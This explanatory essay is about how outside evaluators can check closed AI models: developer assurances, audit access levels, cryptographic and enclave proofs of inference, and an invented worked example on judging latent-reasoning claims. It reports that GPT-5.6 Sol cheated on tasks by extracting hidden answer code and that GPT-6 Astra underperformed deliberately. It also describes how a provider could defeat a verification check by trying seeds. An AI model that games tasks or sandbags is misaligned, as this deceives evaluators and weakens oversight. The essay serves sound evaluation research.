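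When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it asked OpenAI to respond to an "assurance checklist". The responses are developer assurances, statements that an evaluator relies on but may be unable to check. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says they made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later explained that the published report omitted some details and the specific wording of the checklist, along with some longer extracts from GPT-5's reasoning. Sato says the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions, but without the wording readers could not tell exactly what OpenAI had promised.

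In November 2025, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances about a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically. It also said it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR wrote that it had not verified these statements and assumed they were true.

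These assurances mostly guard against a score that is too low, because METR wanted to know whether the model could be more dangerous than it appeared. They are less useful for a test of latent reasoning, where extra work by the server could inflate the score. None of the summarised assurances covers whether OpenAI's usage data counts every token, whether its servers add text to the prompt, or whether the training data included the test tasks. An evaluator could easily add these questions to the next checklist.

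When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it API access to the model's raw written reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR risk assessment. But the reasoning came from OpenAI's servers, so METR still had to trust that it was complete.

Even with this access, METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but did not consider either number robust.

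METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks with 10 business days of API access. It mainly wanted to find out whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's own research, and it did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The published summary therefore does not help estimate what Opus 5.5 can do without written reasoning.

Evaluators have also had access to unreleased models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their hidden raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information.

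### The terms of access

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve each report. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

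Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit METR's summary for Opus 5.5, after which METR approved the final text.

A developer's right of review matters most when the outcome depends on private evidence. Suppose an evaluator finds in server logs that a model writes undeclared text before "direct" answers. Under terms like those for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer could stop the evaluator from publishing this. If the evaluator then published nothing about hidden text, readers could not tell whether it had found none or was not allowed to report it. Evaluators could avoid this by agreeing with the developer in advance that they may always publish yes or no answers to a fixed list of questions.

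Redaction can limit a report even when the evaluator has seen a great deal. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees for a report that METR published in November 2026. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating, but Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give. METR could make that criticism because it had read the public and private versions of Anthropic's report.

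### Proposed levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they assume it may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can use | What they could learn about undeclared reasoning |
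|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access with raw reasoning; written statements | Little beyond what the company says |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Also samples of logs, records of computing use and staff interviews | Undocumented reasoning in the areas they sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Also full access to models, detailed logs and complete accounts of computing use | Most reasoning that the company has not gone to great lengths to hide |
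| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs on all machines and surprise inspections | Even fairly small hidden jobs |

The last column applies Brundage and colleagues' general descriptions to hidden reasoning. They explicitly claim that auditors could detect small, undisclosed runs of a model only at AAL-4. They consider AAL-1 achievable now and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote, and they thought AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 at the earliest.

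The level needed depends on why the reasoning is undeclared. If GPT-4o wrote a few hidden tokens because of an undocumented feature, an AAL-2 auditor could probably discover this by asking an engineer and examining some logs. If OpenAI were deliberately concealing it, the auditor would need AAL-4. Even then, measuring total compute would not be enough, because three extra tokens per request would be too few to detect among the servers' other work. The auditor would need a tamper-proof log of the individual request.

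Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Level 1 includes API access, raw reasoning, the system prompt, and general information about training. Level 2 adds the probabilities of output tokens, fine-tuning, and the settings used to run the model. Level 3 adds the model's activations and a detailed breakdown of its training data.

Level 3 would be the most useful for testing latent reasoning. An evaluator could run a single forward pass on the "Imagine" question, check the answer, and look for "John Lennon" in the activations, as researchers do with open-weight models. Hidden text would no longer matter, because the evaluator would control the run. But all three levels concern a model that the developer provides for evaluation, so they would not show what happens when an ordinary customer sends the same question to the public API.

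In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had tried full access to a closed model's internals, and that no leading company appeared to have disclosed training data beyond what Level 1 requires.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, information about them, and time. Appropriate access may follow best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods, but the Code does not explain what these involve. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these standards.

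Charnock and colleagues think the Code probably requires companies to provide at least Level 1 access, though they acknowledge that others may interpret it differently. The Code requires access to the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures, along with the models' written reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access for full risk assessments. Companies must also provide the system prompt, training data and earlier test results where these are appropriate for the risk and the evaluation method. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had for Opus 5.5.

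The Code could therefore help with two of the six disclosures, the system prompt and the declared reasoning, and sometimes with training data. It addresses systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks, so it gives no right of access to a university researcher who wants to test two-hop reasoning. Nothing in this account of the Code requires a company to prove that its servers did no other work on a request.

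### Proving how a model produced a reply

Researchers have also designed ways for a provider to prove how it answered a request without revealing its model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adds very little overhead for most requests.

The provider first publishes a hash of its model, which is a short code computed from the model file. In practice, any change to the file changes the code. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but it prevents the provider from later claiming to have used a different one.

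When a user sends a request, the server records the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, called logits. It returns the reply, the token count, and a hash of the logits and the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Any later change to the logits or seed can be detected because they would no longer match the hash.

An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then asks for proof after receiving a reply. The server reruns the request with a high-precision version of the model, forcing it to follow the same token sequence. It then proves that it used the model it committed to, that the recorded logits and seed produce those tokens, and that the reply and token count match those tokens. It also reports how much the recorded logits differ from the new ones.

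Small differences are normal because computers round numbers. Guo and colleagues measure them with the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

Here p and q are a token's probabilities under the recorded and the new logits, and the sum covers all tokens. When the server ran Llama 3 70B normally, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. That share rose to 1.7% when the server compressed the weights to 8 bits, and to 11% when it substituted Llama 3 8B.

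A single check often misses compression. At a threshold that would wrongly flag an estimated 1 in 100,000 honest replies, it caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of replies from compressed models, and between 42% and 99% of those from substitutes. But an auditor can check many replies. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the auditor detects 1% of the cheating replies they check, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once is

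N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

Recording and hashing the logits slowed the service by 0.3% to 1.0%. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original run, which is practical for a large provider because few requests need one. It would also be practical for a short capability test. If each one-word answer took 0.1 seconds to compute, proving 1,000 of them would take 11 to 25 hours on one machine.

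### Whether such a proof would reveal hidden reasoning

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE to catch providers that cheat to save money or charge for tokens they did not generate. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and cannot tell which requests come from the auditor. They explicitly exclude providers that do more computation than they declare, so IMMACULATE is not designed to catch undeclared reasoning.

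The method would still detect some hidden reasoning. Suppose that GPT-4o would normally give "Yoko" a probability of 60%, and that writing "John Lennon" in hidden text raises this to 99%. If the server recorded the logits from the run with hidden text, the recorded probability would be 99%, but the check would get 60% because it uses only the user's prompt. The distance would be at least 0.39, far more than rounding normally causes.

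A provider could get around this, because in the published algorithm the server chooses its own random seed. The server could work out the answer in hidden text, run the declared model without that text, and try different seeds until the model chose "Yoko". If the declared model gave "Yoko" a 5% chance, this would take about 20 tries on average. The recorded logits would be genuine and the proof would succeed. A provider could also generate several answers with different seeds and return only the best one.

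Setting the temperature to 0 would largely prevent this, because the model then always picks the most likely token and the seed has no effect. Unless two tokens were almost tied, a successful proof would show that the declared model answers "Yoko Ono" to this prompt. Even if the server also did other work, the conclusion would hold, because the declared model gives the same answer without it.

The provider also keeps secret the design behind the published hash, including the step that turns the model's tokens into a reply and a token count. A provider could commit from the start to a looped transformer, or to software that removes hidden tokens and leaves them out of the count. The proof would then confirm only that the provider had followed its own design. To detect this, an evaluator would have to inspect the design in confidence, though only once for each version.

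### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

A provider can instead run the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that can certify which program it ran. Guo and colleagues report a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. Only certain Nvidia hardware supports this for large models, so companies that use Google's or Amazon's chips would need an expensive redesign. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

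Purely cryptographic proofs do not require trust in any chip, but they take far more computation. Existing systems also work only with whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on the processors companies use for AI. IMMACULATE combines the two approaches. It needs no special hardware for ordinary requests, but its prototype produces proofs in an enclave on a conventional processor.

By default, an enclave certifies only the program that ran inside it. Another server could have worked on the question first and passed on a hint. A tester could prevent this by encrypting the question so that only the enclave could read it. Someone would still have to check that the enclave's program did not write hidden text or send the question elsewhere. A cryptographic proof can show that a fixed calculation leads from the prompt to the answer but, like IMMACULATE, cannot show that the provider did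 nothing else.

Enclaves are not yet ready for tests on the largest models. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried them for evaluations, but only on small systems that customers do not use. Proof of how a model ran also cannot show what it learned in training.

### Why developers keep information secret

Developers fear that competitors will copy their models by training on the models' written reasoning. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tries to make such copying harder in Opus 5.5 with a feature called preserved thinking, which stops API users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. It applies to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Researchers using these accounts therefore can't change an earlier step to see whether the answer changes.

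A second concern is that disclosure could reveal confidential methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to METR's November 2026 report, saying the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to develop AI faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

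There are also security risks. Charnock and colleagues note that attackers could use details of safety filters to get around them, and that evaluators can infer parts of a model's design from its output token probabilities. People who evaluate several companies' models might unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another. Giving evaluators safe access also takes staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

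These are good reasons not to publish a model's reasoning, design or training data, but much weaker reasons to withhold a complete token count, a statement that the server made only one attempt, or the date the server added to the prompt. Those facts would help testers a great deal while giving competitors very little help.

Evaluators can also see sensitive material without making it public. Companies considering an acquisition often have a separate team review confidential records in a controlled environment called a clean room. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI audits, including work at the company's offices and on devices it monitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of every file an evaluator opens, and interfaces that let evaluators study a model without downloading its weights. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should count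 it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

For a test of latent reasoning, a developer could provide a dedicated endpoint that runs a fixed version of the model once per question, adds no text or tools, and returns every token. An evaluator could confirm this setup in a confidential review of the software and publish only the scores. This would cost much less than a full audit, and the developer would not have to reveal the reasoning behind any customer's answers.

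The evaluator could then compare the endpoint with the public API. Suppose a model gets 60% of 1,000 two-hop questions right through the public API and 58% on the endpoint. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and hidden computation probably adds little to the public score. If the model scored only 25% on the endpoint, the public service would have to be doing something the endpoint doesn't do, such as writing hidden text or using a different version of the model. The evaluator could check whether the versions differ with a black-box identity test.

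A provider cannot use IMMACULATE to verify old results, because the server must commit to its records when it answers. For published scores on GPT-4o, the best remaining options are a statement from OpenAI about how it ran the model, or a test endpoint. OpenAI could provide either after the API shutdown in January 2027 if it keeps the weights and the relevant records.

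## A worked example of judging a reported result

The paper in this example and its numbers are invented. It reports that a closed model, called Model X here, correctly answered 300 of 500 two-hop questions (60%) without written reasoning. The questions, like the one about "Imagine", are about real people. The abstract concludes that Model X reasons latently.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is indirect evidence of an ability, and that inferring the ability from the score takes assumptions that evaluators often leave unstated. For this inference, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends that researchers define the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence on each, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For Model X the conditions are that the same model answered throughout, that it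 wrote nothing before its answers, and that it did not simply recall them.

### What the invented paper reports

The standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 64%. Canada's AI safety institute, part of the government department ISED, wants such intervals in almost all evaluations. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives an interval of 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100. Model X's interval accounts only for luck in the choice of questions, so it would be just as narrow if the model had worked out every answer in hidden text.

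The researchers counted the 20 replies that contained visible working as wrong. Even if Model X could have answered all 20 correctly without it, the score would be 64%, so this scoring choice hardly matters.

The single-fact questions are more informative. For 400 of the 500 two-fact questions, Model X got both facts right when asked about them separately. It answered 290 of those 400 correctly, a compositionality gap of 27.5%. It also answered 10 of the other 100 correctly. It could not have done that by combining two facts it had got right separately, so those 10 answers probably came from guesses or shortcuts. At the same 10% rate, guesses and shortcuts would account for about 40 of the 290 correct answers. The number may be higher, because shortcuts are probably more common for familiar facts.

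The researchers called a dated snapshot directly, and a set of prompts repeated at the start and end of the experiment produced similar replies. A change of model is therefore unlikely to explain the score. The remaining explanations are latent reasoning, hidden reasoning and recall (including shortcuts). The calculation below assumes that exactly one of these is the main source of the high score, although more than one could contribute to a real score.

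### Starting values and three pieces of evidence

Suppose that before seeing any results, a reader gives latent reasoning a probability of 0.40, hidden reasoning 0.10 and recall 0.50, with recall highest because the questions are about well-known people. All the numbers are illustrative, but 0.10 may be too low for a model like Gemini 3 Pro before any checks. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* puts the chance that unreturned reasoning seriously inflated that model's score at "a bit less than 10%", and this estimate already takes account of some reassuring checks, such as near-chance scores on four-hop questions.

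The reader then asks how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation:

| Evidence | If latent reasoning | If hidden reasoning | If recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score as high as 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Clean token counts and timing | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Success on invented facts | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

A model could easily score 60% by reasoning in hidden text, but it is less certain that it could do so with latent reasoning alone. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions only when the question was followed by filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300), which let a model do more computation without writing any steps. Without them it scored 46%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% at best.

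For the second row, the API reported no reasoning tokens, and hard questions took no longer than easy ones. Long hidden text would probably have shown up in the timing, but a few tokens would not, so the row uses 0.2. The 0.95 allows for an occasional false alarm.

For the third row, the researchers fine-tuned Model X on invented facts about people and asked questions that joined one of these to a real fact. Model X did much better than chance, which it could hardly have done by recall. A model that reasons latently could easily fail this test, since even Llama 3 8B joined such facts only about a third of the time when Balesni and colleagues tested it. A model that reasons in hidden text would usually succeed.

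Multiplying each starting value by its column gives

latent reasoning: 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.0760

hidden reasoning: 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0162

recall: 0.50 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0057

The total is 0.0979, and dividing each product by it gives the final probabilities. Doing the same after each piece of evidence shows how they change (some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding):

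| | Latent reasoning | Hidden reasoning | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| After the high score | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| After the token and timing checks | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| After the invented-facts test | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

### Why hidden reasoning becomes more likely again

The timing check cuts the probability of hidden reasoning to about 0.04. Passing the invented-facts test then raises it to 0.17, even though a pass seems to support latent reasoning. This happens because the test excludes recall, which had more than half of the probability, and that probability is divided between the other two explanations. The test does not exclude hidden reasoning, and even favours it slightly over latent reasoning, because a model with hidden text is more likely to pass (0.9 against 0.4). Latent reasoning was about 11 times as likely as hidden reasoning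 before the test and about 5 times as likely afterwards.

A reader who remembers only that the timing check "ruled out" hidden reasoning would miss this. After the invented-facts test, the researchers should reconsider hidden reasoning and look for a way to distinguish it from latent reasoning.

One such test would ask the same fine-tuned model to combine two invented facts that it learned from separate documents. Hidden written reasoning would make this easy, but GPT-4o and three other models scored at chance without written reasoning. Suppose Model X also scores at chance, and that the probability of this result is 0.8 if the model uses latent reasoning, 0.1 if it uses hidden written reasoning and 0.9 if it relies on recall. The final probabilities of these three explanations are then about 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. In this example, failing the test supports the paper's claim more than another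 success would.

### How far the conclusion depends on one number

The weakest estimate is the 0.2 probability that the checks would come out clean if Model X had used hidden reasoning. It is based on the assumption that hidden text would usually be long enough to detect. If Model X wrote only a name of two or three tokens, and the provider left those tokens out of its count, the checks might come out clean 90% of the time. Changing 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the probability of latent reasoning from 0.78 to 0.49 and raises that of hidden reasoning to 0.47, so the paper's main claim is about as likely to be false as true. Better timing alone would raise the probability of latent reasoning to 0.90 only if the checks missed hidden reasoning no more than about 3% of the time.

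The starting values matter too:

| Assumption changed | Latent reasoning | Hidden reasoning | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Clean checks are 90% likely despite hidden text | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Hidden reasoning starts at 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Latent reasoning starts at 0.10 and recall at 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

A starting probability of 0.30 for hidden reasoning would suit a model whose reasoning the tester can reduce but not turn off. Zhang had this problem with GPT-6 Astra. For latent reasoning, a starting probability of 0.10 seems too low for a current frontier model. *Physics of Language Models* found little latent reasoning in models with 8 billion parameters, and changing the wording, answer format or kind of two-hop question made no difference. But the Gemini 3 Pro result points the other way and comes from a much stronger model.

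Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the checks are independent given each explanation, so if Model X uses hidden reasoning, passing the timing check must not change its chance of passing the invented-facts test. That is doubtful, because any hidden text that got past the timing check is probably short, and invented names often take more tokens than "John Lennon". If a model using short hidden text passed the invented-facts test only half the time, the 0.9 in the last row of evidence would become 0.5 and the final probability of latent reasoning would be 0.84.

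The results are also difficult to combine because the researchers timed the standard model but taught the invented facts to a fine-tuned copy, which the provider may run differently. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what justifies combining two separately supported claims. The researchers could supply much of the missing justification by repeating the token and timing checks on the fine-tuned copy.

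### Judging a low score

Now suppose that a second invented paper reports a score of 8% for another closed model and concludes that the model cannot do two-hop latent reasoning. Hidden reasoning and recall would have raised the score, so they are no longer the main worry. The main alternative explanations for the low score are weak prompting, suppression (the model can do the task but holds back) and a changed endpoint.

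Weak prompting can make a model seem much less capable than it is. Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 17% to 31% when the prompt included filler tokens. On a related task, adding two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5's score rose from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times and contained no solved examples.

*Best Practice*, completed in 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises evaluators to search for better prompts on questions separate from those used for the reported score. Otherwise, they may find a prompt that happens to suit the test questions and report a score that is too high. As a starting point, the document suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score.

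There is also some evidence for suppression. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples of deliberate underperformance. The Network warns that commercial providers' endpoints sometimes serve a degraded model. It recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating large differences.

Suppose that all four explanations predict a low score equally well. The researchers try better prompts, which hardly help, and then find that the endpoint's replies and single-fact scores match earlier ones:

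| Explanation | Start | Better prompts hardly help | Endpoint looks unchanged | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Weak prompting | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Suppression | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| A changed endpoint | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Suppression ends up slightly more likely than it was at the start because neither check tested for it. The paper can report that the model scored 8% with the best of the prompts tried, and that inability is the most likely reason. Saying that the model "cannot" do the task would be too strong, since someone may later find a better prompt.

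### How strongly to word the result

The first paper's data support several statements about Model X, some much more securely than others:

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The served system answered 60% of these questions correctly | Prompts, replies, scoring rule, dates and a confidence interval |
| It did so without visible reasoning | A check of every reply for working, with the number set aside |
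| It did so without declared reasoning | A setting that reached the server, and token counts that match the visible replies |
| Long hidden reasoning is unlikely | Response times, with the shortest hidden text they could have revealed |
| Recall is unlikely to explain its success | Success on questions that join invented facts to real ones |
| Latent reasoning is the best explanation | All of the above, a test that separates latent from hidden reasoning, and stated assumptions |
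| The model reasons latently | Success on such questions in a run where the tester controls or can verify all the computation |

A paper can qualify for a later wording in the table without qualifying for every earlier one. For example, a paper with excellent evidence against recall but none against hidden reasoning may use the fifth wording but not the fourth.

The invented paper's evidence supports the first five claims. It would also support the sixth if Model X had also failed to join two invented facts. The abstract makes the seventh claim, which API replies alone cannot justify for a closed model. If the developer gave an assurance that the server generated no hidden text, readers could lower their estimate of the probability of hidden reasoning according to how much they trust the developer, but the paper would have to say that its conclusion depends on that assurance.

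*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades claims by scoring studies on construct validity (whether the study defines the property and captures its structure), content validity (whether it covers the property without measuring something else) and external validity (whether the result holds outside the test). If a study is insufficient on any of the three, its claim is "speculative". If it is reasonable on most of them, the claim is "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the direction of the evidence.

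Under this scheme, a two-hop study with no control for hidden reasoning would probably fail on content validity, and its claim about latent reasoning would be speculative however many questions it included. That verdict seems right. The scheme is less helpful for the invented paper, whose control for hidden reasoning works for long text but not for short text. A verdict of "highly plausible" would not show that the paper's claim depends entirely on what the timing check could detect.

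### A reporting checklist

Two pieces of official guidance from 2026 cover much of what a paper like this should report. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how the Network, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, presented its guidance in Seoul alongside shorter posts by individual institutes, among them the Canadian one. Both are general advice on evaluating language models:

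| What to report | The Network | Canada's institute |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim and the purpose of the test | Yes, defined in advance | Yes |
| Model version, provider, dates and all settings | Yes, including reasoning effort | Version and settings |
| Raw replies and token counts for every call | Keep full logs | Not specifically |
| Replies set aside, and the score with and without them | Not specifically | Not specifically |
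| Response times and the shortest hidden text they could reveal | No | No |
| Results on single facts and on invented or unpublished questions | Keep questions private to limit contamination | Use unpublished questions as a control |
| Uncertainty and the remaining rival explanations | Uncertainty only | Confidence intervals and limitations |
| Developer assurances and ties to the developer | No | Ties to the developer |

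The largest gap is undeclared computation. The Network tells evaluators to record the provider and any known details of how it runs the model, but its main concern is a model that performs worse than it should. It does not discuss a server that does extra computation and makes the model look better. It also leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, although the US draft guidance it builds on has a part on analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

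ISED gives more attention to interpretation and recommends that evaluators be as open as they safely can. It also recommends keeping a large share of the test questions secret, since developers could use published ones to generate training data. This conflicts with publishing every prompt and reply. As a compromise, the researchers who tested Model X could publish a random half of their questions with all the replies and save the rest for the next model.
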